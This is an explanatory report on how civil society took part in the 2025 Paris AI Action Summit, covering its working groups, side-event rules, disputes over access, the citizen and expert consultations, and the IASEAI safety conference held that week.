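# Civil society at the 2025 Paris AI Action Summit: consultations, side events and Current AI

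## How could civil society take part in the Paris summit, and who was left out?

The AI Action Summit was an international meeting on artificial intelligence (AI) that France hosted in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. It was the third such summit, after the United Kingdom held the first, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and South Korea and the UK ran the second from Seoul in May 2024, partly online. Carnegie India's *Global Technology Summit Innovation Dialogue 2025 Report* counts the AI Impact Summit that India held in February 2026 as the fourth.

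The Bletchley and Seoul summits had concentrated on the safety of advanced AI. France chose five themes for Paris: public interest AI (data, tools and infrastructure built as shared goods and not mainly for private profit), the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. The organisers also promised a larger role for civil society, meaning organisations and people outside government and business, such as charities, rights groups, unions, think tanks and academic bodies.

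The summit closed AI Action Week, a programme of events that ran in Paris from 6 February. Researchers met on the first two days, and the weekend was devoted to art and culture. On 10 February, governments, companies, researchers, artists and civil society took part in a forum of talks and round tables at the Grand Palais, an exhibition hall in central Paris. On 11 February, heads of state and government met there in plenary session with a smaller group of guests from business, civil society and international organisations.

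The summit produced the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet. Its six priorities include wider access to AI, less concentrated markets and environmental sustainability, and it contains no binding rules. The list of signatories published by the Prime Minister of Canada has 60 entries, comprising 58 states (counting the Vatican), the European Union and the African Union Commission. HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gives a total of 64. China signed, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. Reuters reported that Washington gave no immediate reason, while a spokesperson for the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, said the UK would only sign what was in its national interest. The UK government also complained that the text contained little on global governance.

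### The routes in

Anne Bouverot, President Macron's special envoy for the summit, ran the preparations with five envoys, one for each theme. A steering committee of governments and international institutions, with some members from academia, companies and civil society, sat above the envoys. According to the *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*, the committee met five times and gave the working groups their general direction. Membership was the most direct way for an organisation outside government to influence the agenda, and few such organisations were members. One was Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose partners include technology companies, charities and universities.

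The five working groups, which the organisers also called contact groups, did the detailed preparation from the summer of 2024. Their job was to jointly develop the summit's "outcomes", meaning the initiatives, pledges and papers that France wanted to announce in February. The groups differed considerably in size and make-up, and the press kit does not use the same units to describe them all.

| Working group | Envoy | Who took part, by the press kit's count |
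|---|---|---|
| Public interest AI | Martin Tisné | More than 200 people, who had met three times since June 2024 |
| Future of work | Sana de Courcelles | Almost 40 representatives of governments, unions and employers, academia and companies |
| Innovation and culture | Roxanne Varza | More than 150 organisations in 20 countries gave their views for its work on sustainable AI |
| Trust in AI | Guillaume Poupard | More than 20 states, the European Commission, major international organisations, some 50 civil society organisations and around 30 companies |
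| Global governance | Henri Verdier | 70 partners, from states to civil society |

Members of these groups could shape specific outcomes of the summit. The public interest group worked on the fund that became Current AI. Companies at the summit also backed a Pledge for a Trustworthy AI in the World of Work. According to Partnership on AI's *AI Action Summit*, the organisation's own guidelines informed the pledge, including a clause on the people who label and clean data for AI companies.

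The governance group had less to show. *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, by its co-chairs, Singh and Verdier, lists 29 states, 6 international organisations, 7 technology companies and 10 civil society organisations, so civil society made up just under a fifth of the group. (The press kit gives a total of 70 rather than 52.) Over seven months the group mapped the subjects that AI governance has to cover, then compiled a review of existing initiatives from what the bodies running them reported. The group's rapporteurs decided not to publish the review because they had neither the capacity nor the standing to check it. They shared it only with the group's members, the international organisations concerned and the diplomats working on the UN's Global Digital Compact. The co-chairs themselves concluded that the range of issues called for a designed system of AI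 governance, but conceded that the group had not properly debated the question.

Civil society could also contribute in less formal ways. Anyone could propose an event for the "Road to the Summit", a series of about a hundred preparatory meetings around the world, or submit a project to a showcase of public interest AI. The Paris Peace Forum selected about 50 projects for the showcase. Citizens and experts could respond to two consultations, and the envoys held five meetings for civil society.

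The official participation figures are easy to confuse. The press kit gives "more than 700" for the people in the five working groups, who included officials and company staff, and 800 for the companies and civil society organisations that the organisers consulted. More than 500 organisations attended the five civil society meetings. The French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs' *AI Action Summit* (2025) gives "more than 800 participants" for the working groups, which differs from the press kit's 700 and is unrelated to its 800. The two sources also differ on the steering committee, with some 40 countries and institutions in one and some 30 in the other. Neither gives the number of working group members who came from civil society.

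The next route was an invitation to the Grand Palais. According to the press kit, almost 100 countries would attend, along with over a thousand representatives of companies and civil society, invited for their commitment to "the action promoted by the Summit" and their wish to contribute to debate. Guests could speak on panels, raise their concerns with ministers informally and gain visibility, but they could hardly change the declaration. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records that all the delegations of EU member states had approved the Union's endorsement of the declaration by the evening of 6 February, four days before the forum opened. On 7 February the Council sent delegations the text "to be adopted" in Paris, with a small change to the title. Any later substantive change would presumably have meant going back to the delegations.

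That timing fits a pattern described in *AI Governance* (2025), a report by the French digital policy think tank Renaissance Numérique. The report divides a decision into five stages: agenda-setting, drafting, validation, implementation and review. Civil society tends to have the most room to act in the first and last stages, when it can publish, campaign and criticise, and the least when an institution validates a text. In Paris, the steering committee and working groups met while the agenda and drafts were still open. The forum, where most of the civil society guests appeared, took place after drafting had ended.

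### What official recognition of a side event involved

Organisations without an invitation could still hold their own event and ask the summit team to recognise it. Under the summit's *Charter for the official recognition of Side-Events of the AI Action Summit*, an official side event had to take place on 11 February, in or around Paris, and address one of the summit's themes. Organisers had to seek a diverse range of participants, with particular attention to gender, and remove barriers to attendance where they could. Entry had to be free. Organisers had to cover all costs and could expect no support from the French government, "financial or otherwise".

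To apply for recognition, an organiser submitted a description of the event, its format and its conditions of participation, along with a commitment to the charter. A committee from the summit team decided which events to approve. Approved organisers could use the summit logo and mention their event's connection to the summit in their publicity. They had to promote the summit and its objectives, and submit a paper afterwards summarising the event's results. The team could withdraw recognition from an event that broke the charter's principles. Business events and evening events went through separate programmes.

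Free entry helped inclusion because a student or small charity already in Paris could attend a discussion that a commercial conference would have charged hundreds of euros for. But it moved the cost to organisers, who needed a room, staff and often travel money for speakers. Renaissance Numérique (2025), which ran an official side event on civil society's role in AI governance, had six partner organisations and a law firm to host it. A group from Nairobi or Asunción with no Paris network would have found it much harder to arrange such support.

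The charter also required groups to promote the summit if they wanted the logo, which was awkward for any rights group that thought the event badly designed. The summit team judged whether groups had kept this commitment. However, the charter did not forbid criticism, and groups critical of the summit did hold official events.

The side events came too late to influence the Paris summit. They ran on the day of the leaders' plenary, and their organisers filed results papers afterwards. The charter does not name a reader for the papers or promise a reply. The papers could still inform later meetings, and Renaissance Numérique planned to send the "wish list" from its event to the organisers of the next summit. Renaissance Numérique counted at least 70 side events on 11 February. The foreign ministry had announced more than 100 for that day, a figure that includes the Business Day at Station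 F, a start-up campus.

### The dispute over access

On the day the summit opened, Amnesty International (2025) called the participation of civil society and human rights activists in the main agenda "wholly inadequate". Damini Satija, who directs its programme on technology and human rights, also criticised the organisers for giving no support to advocates and community representatives who needed a French visa. This complaint mainly concerns people from the Global Majority, the countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East, where most people live. Unlike an advocate from Berlin, one from Lagos must get a visa appointment, pay a fee, show proof of funds and wait several weeks, so a late invitation may be impossible to use.

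The digital rights organisation Access Now got into the summit, as did some of its partners, mostly from within the EU. In *AI Action Summit*, Access Now nonetheless regretted that the organisers had invited "only a few civil society organizations", especially from the Global Majority, and had given the platform to technology companies instead. In *AI Summit* (2025), the freedom of expression group ARTICLE 19 cited money and opaque invitation processes as the barriers.

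In her introduction to the press kit, Bouverot called the summit "unprecedented in its inclusiveness", citing the 700 people in the working groups and the 800 organisations consulted. Accounts from some participants outside government partly support her claim. Partnership on AI praised the regular working group consultations and the open calls for ideas, and credited the wider agenda with prompting a week of side events that drew thousands of people. *The AI Action Summit & Civil Society's (Possible) Impact*, by Creative Commons, the non-profit behind the open copyright licences, reports "a welcome diversity of civil society voices on panels and in workshops", and a tone that other organisations found very different from the British and Korean summits. Creative Commons had a place on a panel about international governance, but acknowledged that civil society may not "hold the pen" on declarations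 or be in the negotiating room. Some participants came from outside Europe and the United States. *AI Action Summit*, by the Paraguayan digital rights group TEDIC, describes how the group's head, Maricarmen Sequera, took part at the Grand Palais among more than 1,000 attendees.

The two sides were largely talking about different things. Bouverot's numbers describe the preparation, whereas Amnesty and Access Now objected to who attended in February. A summit can consult widely for eight months and still invite a narrow group. Neither side offers much evidence about the invitations. Amnesty didn't count the advocates kept away by visa trouble, and Access Now's "few" is an impression, though from people who were there. The favourable accounts come from organisations with a seat on the steering committee or a speaking slot, so they probably leave out the experience of groups that never got a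 visa.

*The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, a January 2026 paper, finds a "glaring absence" of Global Majority leadership in the summits that Britain, South Korea and France convened.

The verdict of *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) needs qualifying for Paris, because India co-chaired the summit, belonged to all five working groups and co-chaired the one on governance. This gave a Global Majority government a share in running the event, but it did not help Indian charities that could not afford the flight.

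### Three demands, before and after Paris

Days before the summit, Renaissance Numérique turned its diagnosis into a list of requests. Lenoir, Galissaire and Lucas, who wrote its report, asked the organisers for three things:

1. Open and public selection of the civil society members of expert groups, with places for more than the best-established organisations.
2. A duty to respond to contributions, so that people who send in evidence learn what became of it.
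3. Dedicated funding, including money inside the budgets of working groups and committees to pay for civil society's part in them.

The think tank drew its reasons from three seminars it held in 2024. Organisations face more calls for input than they can answer, some with questionnaires dozens of pages long, and rarely hear how officials used the replies. Funding is scarce and unevenly spread. Groups from Asia, Africa and Latin America were a small minority of the 130 AI organisations in a Stanford University database, and Google, Microsoft and IBM were among the most common funders. Data Privacy Brasil's *Global AI governance* reproduces an open letter with the same demands, which argues that civil society is typically heard "only" after the decisions, as a box to tick. The letter had more than 40 signatories at first and over 80 by the end of the summit. Although it criticised regional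 imbalance, most of its early signatories worked in Europe or North America.

The summits have changed most in how they select participants. Before Bletchley, more than 100 organisations signed an open letter to the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, calling the meeting a "closed-door event". Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded 'missed opportunity'* reports their complaint that the government had involved civil society only selectively and had left out the workers and communities most affected by AI. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) puts attendance at 100 in Bletchley, over 1,000 in Paris and a recorded 600,000 in Delhi, the first summit people could attend without an invitation. Paris was therefore considerably more open than the summits before it. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) recommends the Paris working groups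 and affiliated events as one model for including people outside government.

Civil society can attend a summit in greater numbers and still have less access to decision-makers. The few civil society organisations that Britain admitted to Bletchley sat in round tables with ministers and the heads of the largest AI companies. Deccan Herald's *Empty rhetoric of AI summits is failing the public* judges that summit, despite its exclusivity, the closest the series has come to concrete commitments. In Delhi the government accredited civil society sessions and put some of them on the main agenda, but the organisers kept civil society out on the day Prime Minister Narendra Modi spoke, with heads of state and senior executives present. Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, call this a "participation paradox", in which organisers invite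 civil society to speak on more and more panels but still leave it out of setting the agenda and making decisions. They write that the Paris working groups had "variable impact" and that access to the main summit was restricted. The four work for the Global Network Initiative, a coalition of companies and civil society groups, and for a research centre in Delhi. Both organisations ran a large event beside the Indian summit, so they have a stake in the argument but also first-hand knowledge of how access worked.

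There has been much less progress on the duty to respond. Hickok and colleagues find that none of the summits had a defined procedure for turning outside contributions into results, or a mechanism for tracking from one summit to the next whether governments kept their promises. India did publish the outcomes of its working groups, whereas the Paris governance group did not publish its review.

The United Nations has gone somewhat further. Its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the Paris signatories had pledged to help start, first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries and over 1,000 organisations from outside government. The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, had consulted for months beforehand, online, in person and in writing. *The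 UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) reports that civil society sent the largest share of the written submissions and that more than half of all submissions came from Asia and Africa. The co-chairs also asked contributors how to structure the Dialogue, whereas Paris had mostly left such agenda questions to its steering committee. But Aneja and Gupta could not tell how far the co-chairs would use the answers, and the published summary falls short of a reply to participants.

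The Geneva meeting again gave civil society few opportunities to engage governments directly. In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five civil society coalitions welcomed the meeting as a start but found that these opportunities "remained limited" and that women and Indigenous Peoples had too small a part. Some of their requests are modest. They want the UN to tell speakers when they are on the list, settle panel changes at least two weeks ahead, and give people who cannot attend or cannot get the floor another way to contribute.

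The hosts have mostly left funding to others. France's charter ruled out support for side events. More than 50 experts, most of them from the Global Majority, received travel money for Delhi through a project of the Global Network Initiative and its Indian partner. The Global Network Initiative's *Summary of AI Impact Summit Activities* lists Google, Amazon, Airbnb and foundations such as MacArthur as sponsors of the project's main event there. This funding helped people attend, but Lenoir and colleagues had asked for money that was independent as well as sufficient. The visa problem that Amnesty raised in Paris also persists. The five coalitions asked the UN to help participants, especially those from the Global South, with visas before the Dialogue's second session in New York in May 2027.

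## What did the consultations ask, and did the summit act on the answers?

People who could not get to Paris could contribute in writing to two consultations, one for citizens and one for experts. Five organisations ran them in parallel in the autumn of 2024, in partnership with the French presidency. Make.org, a French company that runs online consultations, supplied the platform for citizens. The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, led the expert consultation. The other three organisations were the university Sciences Po, the AI and Society Institute at the École normale supérieure (ENS-PSL), and the French Digital Council, which advises the government. *Launch of an Open Consultation to Engage Citizens, Academics, and Civil Society* (2024) names the insurer AXA and the consultancy Capgemini Invent as supporters.

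The consultation organisers were close to the summit team, which gave their findings a route to officials. ENS-PSL's undated page *AI and Society Institute* lists Bouverot, the summit envoy, on the institute's steering committee. The partners promised the summit organisers a summary in December 2024, and Make.org said it would pass the results to the five working groups. It told participants it would publish the results but did not promise them an answer from governments.

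### From proposal to idea

The citizen consultation ran from 18 September to 4 November 2024 and asked a single question: "What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?" Make.org gave the same title to its report, *What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?* (2024), and to its online results page. Between them they explain how the process worked:

1. A participant wrote a proposal, usually a sentence long and often starting with "We need to".
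2. Make.org screened the proposals. Its report counts 575 submitted and 502 validated.
3. Participants voted for or against each other's proposals, or stayed neutral. They could also add a label: "Favourite", "Realistic", "Obvious" or "Nonsense!".
4. Make.org sorted the proposals by their votes. Those with more than 60% in favour went into a "consensus zone". Those with less than 60% in favour and more than 15% against went into a "controversy zone". Proposals that more than 60% of voters opposed counted as rejected, and a large neutral vote (over 40%) also kept a proposal out of both zones.
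5. Analysts removed borderline cases. To stay in, a consensus proposal needed more than 63% in favour, and a controversial one needed less than 55% in favour and more than 20% against. They then grouped proposals that made similar points into 15 popular ideas and 9 controversial ones.

Make.org's algorithm classifies the ideas using both the votes and the labels, but the results page does not give the weight of each.

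In all, 11,661 people took part and cast 121,325 votes. The number of proposals varies by source, with 649 on the results page, 575 in the report and "more than 570" on the consultation's home page. Make.org does not explain the difference.

### What people agreed on, and what divided them

The report's governance and democracy theme, one of six, included four popular ideas. Monitoring AI's expansion and defining its role in society more clearly had 86% support. Common ethics and global governance had 85%, using AI to safeguard democracies 84%, and stronger legal frameworks 81%.

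The first heading combines 34 proposals, many of them about keeping AI under human control and out of human decisions. Under global governance, people suggested a worldwide or European ethics committee and regular reports on AI modelled on those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body. The legal proposals included a dedicated government agency and a scheme like the CE mark, which manufacturers put on products to declare that they meet European rules. Another popular idea, with 27 proposals, was to limit AI to particular uses and sectors. People wanted restrictions in recruitment, education and weapons, and were more relaxed about its use in medical research.

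The most divisive proposals ranged from a total ban to cutting costs in hospitals. The remaining votes in each row were neutral.

| Proposal | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Stop using AI, because of the perverse uses people already make of it | 49% | 39% |
| Ban AI outright | 44% | 38% |
| Speed up judicial investigations with AI, even in old cases | 50% | 36% |
| Simplify all administrative procedures with AI | 43% | 43% |
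| Offer students AI tools for revision | 40% | 40% |
| Use AI as a "cost killer" in certain administrations | 40% | 44% |
| Help judges manage and apply sentences for repeat offenders | 33% | 55% |
| Bring AI management and decision-making tools into hospitals to save money | 28% | 59% |

Axel Dauchez, Make.org's president, interpreted the results at a public debate in Paris on 7 February 2025. In the transcript, Conseil national du numérique's *IA : la voie citoyenne*, he describes participants as rather open to AI, including in public services and medical diagnosis. But he said most people wanted AI to serve human decisions, not replace them, and did not want public services to use it only to rationalise.

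The votes on the courts fit this distinction well. Half of voters would let AI speed up an investigation, but only a third would let it help judges with sentencing. The hospital proposal is harder to interpret because it combines decision-making with saving money, and either could have put people off. The distinction also doesn't explain the even split on administrative procedures. That idea attracted 56 proposals, more than any other, and most of them concerned form-filling and tracking requests.

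The organisers summed up the result as "constructive vigilance", meaning support for using AI on condition of strong safeguards. Of the 15 popular ideas, 11 are for oversight, limits, protection, training or research into AI's biases. The other four are to use AI to diagnose illness, improve public services gradually, anticipate natural disasters and protect democracy. Of the nine controversial ideas, one is to stop using AI, and the other eight are to extend its use or help people adapt to it. Participants who wanted to use AI could agree on a few specific purposes, but much less on AI in general. Even a proposal to build confidence in AI and make it an ethical tool for everyone drew 53% against and 32% for.

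Make.org's report gives the constructive half more weight than voters did. Each theme ends with a commentary that did not come from participants. One is headed "Regulate to unlock the full potential of AI". Another urges more AI training for teachers, although voters had split 40% to 42% on requiring secondary school teachers to take AI courses and bring AI into their lessons. An official who skimmed the report could easily have mistaken the commentary for the public's view.

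### What the numbers can show

Participants chose to take part, so the percentages show the views of those who voted, not of the public as a whole. Voters probably cared more about AI than people who didn't take part, and may have been more worried or more enthusiastic about it.

Older people were also overrepresented in the voting. People aged 55 and over cast 53% of the votes but made up 42% of the population Make.org used for comparison. People aged 16 to 44 made up the same share of that population but cast 29% of the votes. The age table counts votes rather than voters, so a few very active older participants could account for part of the gap.

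That reference population is French. The report takes its percentages from INSEE, France's national statistics office, and they are the same as those in *Comment l’IA peut-elle améliorer la vie des Français en limitant les risques ?* (2025), the report on Make.org's later, France-only consultation on AI. People aged 55 and over cast 40% of the votes in that consultation, close to their share of the population, so using the platform did not make the 2024 skew inevitable. The report on the later consultation also counts almost three times as many participants (33,922) but only 102,236 votes, about three each.

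The countries where the 11,661 participants lived are unknown. Make.org's 2024 report breaks participation down by gender, age and status (citizen, civil society or academic), but not by country. The Future Society nevertheless describes "more than 10,000 citizens and 200 experts worldwide". People anywhere were invited to take part, but only in English or French. The first names beside the most controversial proposals, among them Maryline, Gégé, Jeannine and Théo, suggest that participants were largely French. A comparison with INSEE data, which are French national statistics, would also make little sense for a sample spread over several continents. The consultation is therefore weak evidence about what people in the Global Majority want, even though the Paris summit was meant to broaden participation beyond Europe.

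Participants cast about 10 votes each on average, so the typical participant saw only a small fraction of the proposals. The 649 proposals on the results page received an average of 187 votes each, or 242 if only the 502 validated ones received votes. If the proposal to ban AI received an average number, the margin of error on the gap between supporters and opponents would be 11 to 13 percentage points, even if its voters were a random sample. The actual gap was six points, so it would be wrong to report from these figures that more people wanted a ban than opposed one.

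Random error is a much smaller problem for the popular ideas, which pool the votes on many proposals. But a proposal needed more than 63% support to count towards a popular idea, so a score of 81% or 86% is partly a result of this selection. Less popular proposals on the same subject went into another category. For example, training people to use AI ethically is a popular idea, while putting AI into the school curriculum is a controversial one.

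The consultation is more useful as a source of arguments and distinctions. It identified purposes that a varied group of people could accept, and it showed how quickly they stopped agreeing when a proposal mentioned sentencing or cutting costs. A working group could have learned from this without knowing how many French people or Kenyans agreed.

### What the experts recommended

The expert consultation had no voting. Academics, research institutes and civil society organisations sent written contributions on the summit's themes through a separate platform. The Future Society reports that it heard from more than 200 contributors on five continents, including unions and scientific organisations, and drew up recommendations in five areas:

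- **Global governance.** An "International Scientific Cooperation on AI Risks", and new ways for civil society and the Global Majority to participate.
- **Shared safety standards.** Clear thresholds for oversight, and a report card on whether AI companies keep their commitments.
- **Education and work.** A global initiative on AI education and critical thinking, and an international task force on disruption to the labour market.
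- **Environment.** A "GreenAI Leaderboard" comparing AI systems, together with mandatory efficiency standards.
- **Public interest uses.** Applications in healthcare, climate action and the fight against disinformation.

The consultation's final report turned the contributions into 15 deliverables, or measures that the summit could launch or endorse. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops ways to study AI systems without exposing private data, describes four that drew on its submission in *Towards an inclusive AI governance process ahead of the AI Action Summit*. One is the company report card, for which OpenMined suggested ways to check compliance while protecting sensitive information. Another is a set of global auditing standards, covering risk evaluations before release, monitoring of systems in use and independent audits. The third is a common testing framework for the government-backed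 AI safety institutes, which had formed an international network in November 2024. The fourth is an "AI Commons" through which citizens, especially from marginalised communities, could help design AI.

These expert recommendations are far more specific than the citizens' ideas. Constance de Leusse, who directs the AI and Society Institute, told the February debate that citizens and experts agreed on most aspirations and solutions. They did share broad aims, including human oversight, less environmental damage, and the use of AI in healthcare and against disinformation. But the citizens had not voted on a report card or a testing framework, so their support for the broad aims doesn't necessarily extend to those proposals.

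### Did the summit implement 55% of it?

On 28 February 2025, less than three weeks after the summit, The Future Society published an assessment concluding that the summit had implemented 55% of the recommendations. It identified two major omissions, citing 77% support among citizens for corporate accountability and 68% for risk thresholds, the points at which an AI system becomes dangerous enough to require extra safeguards or a halt.

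None of the 24 ideas in Make.org's report has either omission as its title. The Future Society presumably matched the experts' recommendations to related citizen proposals, which is reasonable but leaves room for judgement. "Risk thresholds" is a specialist term, and a person who voted to keep AI under control may have had something quite different in mind.

The Future Society's score of 55% could not have come from a simple count of the 15 deliverables, since eight would give 53% and nine would give 60%. The organization must have given partial credit, used a different list or rounded loosely. Partial credit would make sense, because much of what the summit launched resembles a recommendation without fully meeting it. *10 AI Governance Priorities* (Jeanmaire, Galissaire and colleagues, 2025), which has three co-authors from The Future Society, lists Current AI, observatories on AI and work,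 and an energy leaderboard among the initiatives through which the summit "partly addressed" the gaps in governance.

The experts wanted a task force to address labour disruption, but what emerged was a network of observatories. *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement*, from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes the network as a voluntary platform for sharing knowledge, building capacity and dialogue. It can study job losses but has no mandate to act on them. The environmental recommendation called for a leaderboard and mandatory standards, and the leaderboard is the easier of the two. With only 15 items to score, the result depends considerably on how much credit each of these recommendations receives.

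The assessment also came from The Future Society, which had helped to run the consultation. The organisation had reason to want a high score, which would show that its work had mattered, but also a low one, which would strengthen its case for tougher rules. It did publicise the failures. Still, an assessor with no part in the consultation would have been more convincing, particularly on the partial cases.

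Even a perfectly fair score would measure how far the summit's results matched the recommendations. It could not show that the recommendations caused them, and several of the closest matches were under way before the experts reported:

- **The science of AI risks.** The International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by an international panel of experts, began after the Bletchley summit. An interim version appeared in May 2024, four months before the consultation opened. It is the nearest equivalent both to the experts' scientific cooperation and to the IPCC-style reports that citizens suggested.
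- **Joint testing.** The safety institutes ran their first joint test in San Francisco in November 2024 and a second in Paris in February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to third joint testing exercise*. The network has continued since, under a new name. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* describes its focus as the science of evaluating advanced AI.
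- **The energy leaderboard.** In the Paris Peace Forum's *AI Energy Star Ratings* (2025), a project description for the summit, the AI company Hugging Face and its partners report that they had already launched a pilot.
- **Current AI.** The working group behind the fund had been meeting since June 2024.

The consultation may have helped such projects by giving officials evidence of outside support, but the French government would very probably have announced most of them anyway. Five days before the summit, Bouverot told a parliamentary committee to expect two concrete initiatives, a foundation for public interest AI and a coalition for sustainable AI. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 31* (2025) also records her describing a clear economic aim of putting France and Europe on the AI map.

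The citizens' views can also be compared with the summit declaration, which governments agreed to directly. Concern for the environment appears in both. The declaration also makes wider access to AI a priority, although "improve accessibility to AI" was among the ideas that divided participants. These are not strictly the same question, because the declaration deals largely with gaps between countries, while the citizens were discussing whether to make AI free for everyone. Stronger legal frameworks had 81% support, but the declaration contains no binding rules.

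Many of the experts cared most about whether the summit would hold companies accountable. At Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies had promised to define the levels of risk they would consider intolerable and to publish their safety frameworks before the Paris summit. A report card would have shown which companies had kept the promise, and government thresholds would have reduced their freedom to set their own limits. Both would have put pressure on the companies, unlike a leaderboard or an observatory. *France's AI Action Summit*, by the American think tank CSIS, attributes the "extreme disappointment" of many civil society groups to leaders preferring to talk about accelerating AI rather than about guardrails. When Jeanmaire and colleagues asked 44 organisations to rank priorities later in February 2025, binding red lines came first and independent audits second.

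## What happened at the side events and parallel gatherings?

Most civil society activity during AI Action Week took place away from the Grand Palais, at events run by dozens of organisations. Some organisers had the summit team's recognition, others chose that week because summit attendees were already in Paris, and a few came to oppose the summit.

| Date (February 2025) | Event | Main organisers |
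|---|---|---|
| 6–7 | Conference on safe and ethical AI, at the headquarters of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation | International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) |
| 6–7 | AI, Science and Society conference, south of Paris | Institut Polytechnique de Paris |
| 7 | Citizens' morning | Economic, Social and Environmental Council; French Digital Council |
| 8 | Participatory AI symposium (PAIRS) | Researchers and practitioners of public participation |
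| 8–9 | Culture weekend, in several French cities | Summit organisers |
| 10 | Forum at the Grand Palais | French government |
| 10 | Counter-summit, Théâtre de la Concorde | Éric Sadin and the journalists' union SNJ |
| 11 | Leaders' plenary, official side events, Business Day | French government; many hosts; France Digitale |
| 12 | "Recovery brunch" for about 30 civil society experts | Ada Lovelace Institute; AI and Society Institute |

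The published totals for side events cover different periods. Renaissance Numérique reports "at least 70" on 11 February alone, and the foreign ministry reports "more than 100" that day, including business events. CSIS counts around 100 over about ten days, some of them independent of the government. Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights A Shifting Policy Landscape* (2025) gives nearly 100 worldwide between 6 and 11 February. If 70 took place on 11 February, the CSIS and Stanford totals leave only about 30 for the other days, which seems low. Both are probably round numbers that miss some unofficial events.

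### The safety conference at the OECD

The week opened with an AI safety conference held by the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). A steering committee led by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, began work in May 2024 to create a global civil society voice on AI safety, according to CDAC Network, a humanitarian group that later joined the association. IASEAI became a registered non-profit that November, three months before the conference.

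In-person attendance was free but by invitation. Applicants had to send a statement of interest or propose a talk or poster, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)*. Anyone could watch the livestream, so CDAC Network's figure of "thousands of participants" presumably includes online viewers.

According to Forrester's *Lessons From The Inaugural Conference Of The International Association*, Russell began by saying that humanity could have safe and ethical AI or no AI at all, but that "we are currently pursuing a third option". He compared this to the whole human race boarding an aeroplane that must stay in the air forever, with no safety standards in place.

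Several speakers wanted to stop short of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Max Tegmark, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, made the case in steps. Knott, in *What happened at the Paris AI Summit*, summarises it:

1. The benefits that people want, such as better healthcare, need only "tool AI", which helps with particular tasks.
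2. Nobody knows how to control AGI, and it may not be far away.
3. Regulators can therefore treat AI companies as they treat drug companies, which have to satisfy an agency before they sell anything.
4. China and the United States would each gain from regulating AGI at home, because neither would survive losing control of it. An international agreement could follow.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, also argued for tool AI. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, said that nobody should develop fully autonomous AI agents. These proposals depend largely on whether regulators can tell a tool from an agent, and companies have a strong incentive to call their products tools.

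The economist Joseph Stiglitz thought the main problem was companies whose interests differ from society's. He considered trillion-dollar companies "testimony to regulatory failure" and warned that one firm could come to dominate AI. He said regulation could narrow the gap between private and public interests, but always imperfectly. SCTY's *AI at a Crossroads* (2025) quotes his conclusion that "getting alignment is essentially impossible". If he is right, solving the technical problem of alignment would not be enough, because an AI system that did exactly what its owner wanted would serve the owner's interests even where they differed from society's.

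Other speakers discussed harms already under way. The journalist Maria Ressa argued that online platforms reward lying and that their recommendation algorithms help autocrats win elections. Kate Crawford, who studies AI's social and environmental effects, warned that more efficient models could increase total energy use by encouraging people to use them more. She wanted regulators to make companies report their energy sources and emissions in full.

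The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield addressed the objection that it is too early to regulate AI. She agreed that nobody yet knew the right limits and standards, but said governments should build the capacity to act so that they can respond once they do know.

### The ten-point call and the declaration

On the last day of the conference, IASEAI issued a ten-point call to action for lawmakers, academics and the public. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *The path to safe, ethical AI* describes it as drawn from the research and discussions there. Among other things, IASEAI asked governments to recognise the significance of new developments in AI, prevent AI from disrupting institutions and society, and increase publicly funded research. It also recommended global cooperation and binding safety standards.

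The summit declaration overlaps with the call on cooperation. It also partly overlaps on public investment, through its public interest AI platform, and on social disruption, through its network of observatories on work. The two texts differ most on safety. The declaration commends the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on safety and notes the voluntary commitments companies made there, but sets no standards of its own. Knott, a computer scientist from New Zealand who attended the week, points out that it does not mention the International AI Safety Report, which governments had commissioned at Bletchley. The declaration also covers only civil uses of AI, according to a note in the text of the French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs.

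The call had almost no chance of changing this because IASEAI published it on 7 February, and all the EU's member states had approved the declaration by the evening before. If the conference had been held in November, the call might have reached the drafters in time.

The Future of Life Institute went further than IASEAI and urged countries not to sign. CSIS reports that the institute considered the declaration extremely vague and lacking in ambition. Tegmark said the text "completely ignores" the consensus reached at Bletchley on the risks of smarter-than-human AI. In its recommendations for the summit, the institute had offered France the same support it had given previous hosts (Future of Life Institute, 2024). On 31 January 2025, its head of summits still expected the safety report to be presented in Paris (Bello, 2025, *Context and Agenda for the 2025 AI Action Summit*).

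The institute was also one of IASEAI's funders. Future of Life Institute's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2025), published five days before the conference, lists a $1.85 million grant for general support. The institute's protest and IASEAI's call therefore came from closely connected groups, which makes them weaker evidence of discontent than if the groups had been independent.

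The US and UK refused to sign the declaration, but largely for reasons other than Tegmark's. According to CSIS, the US reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateralism, inclusivity and the environment. The UK's objection was somewhat closer to his. It said the text avoided "harder questions around national security".

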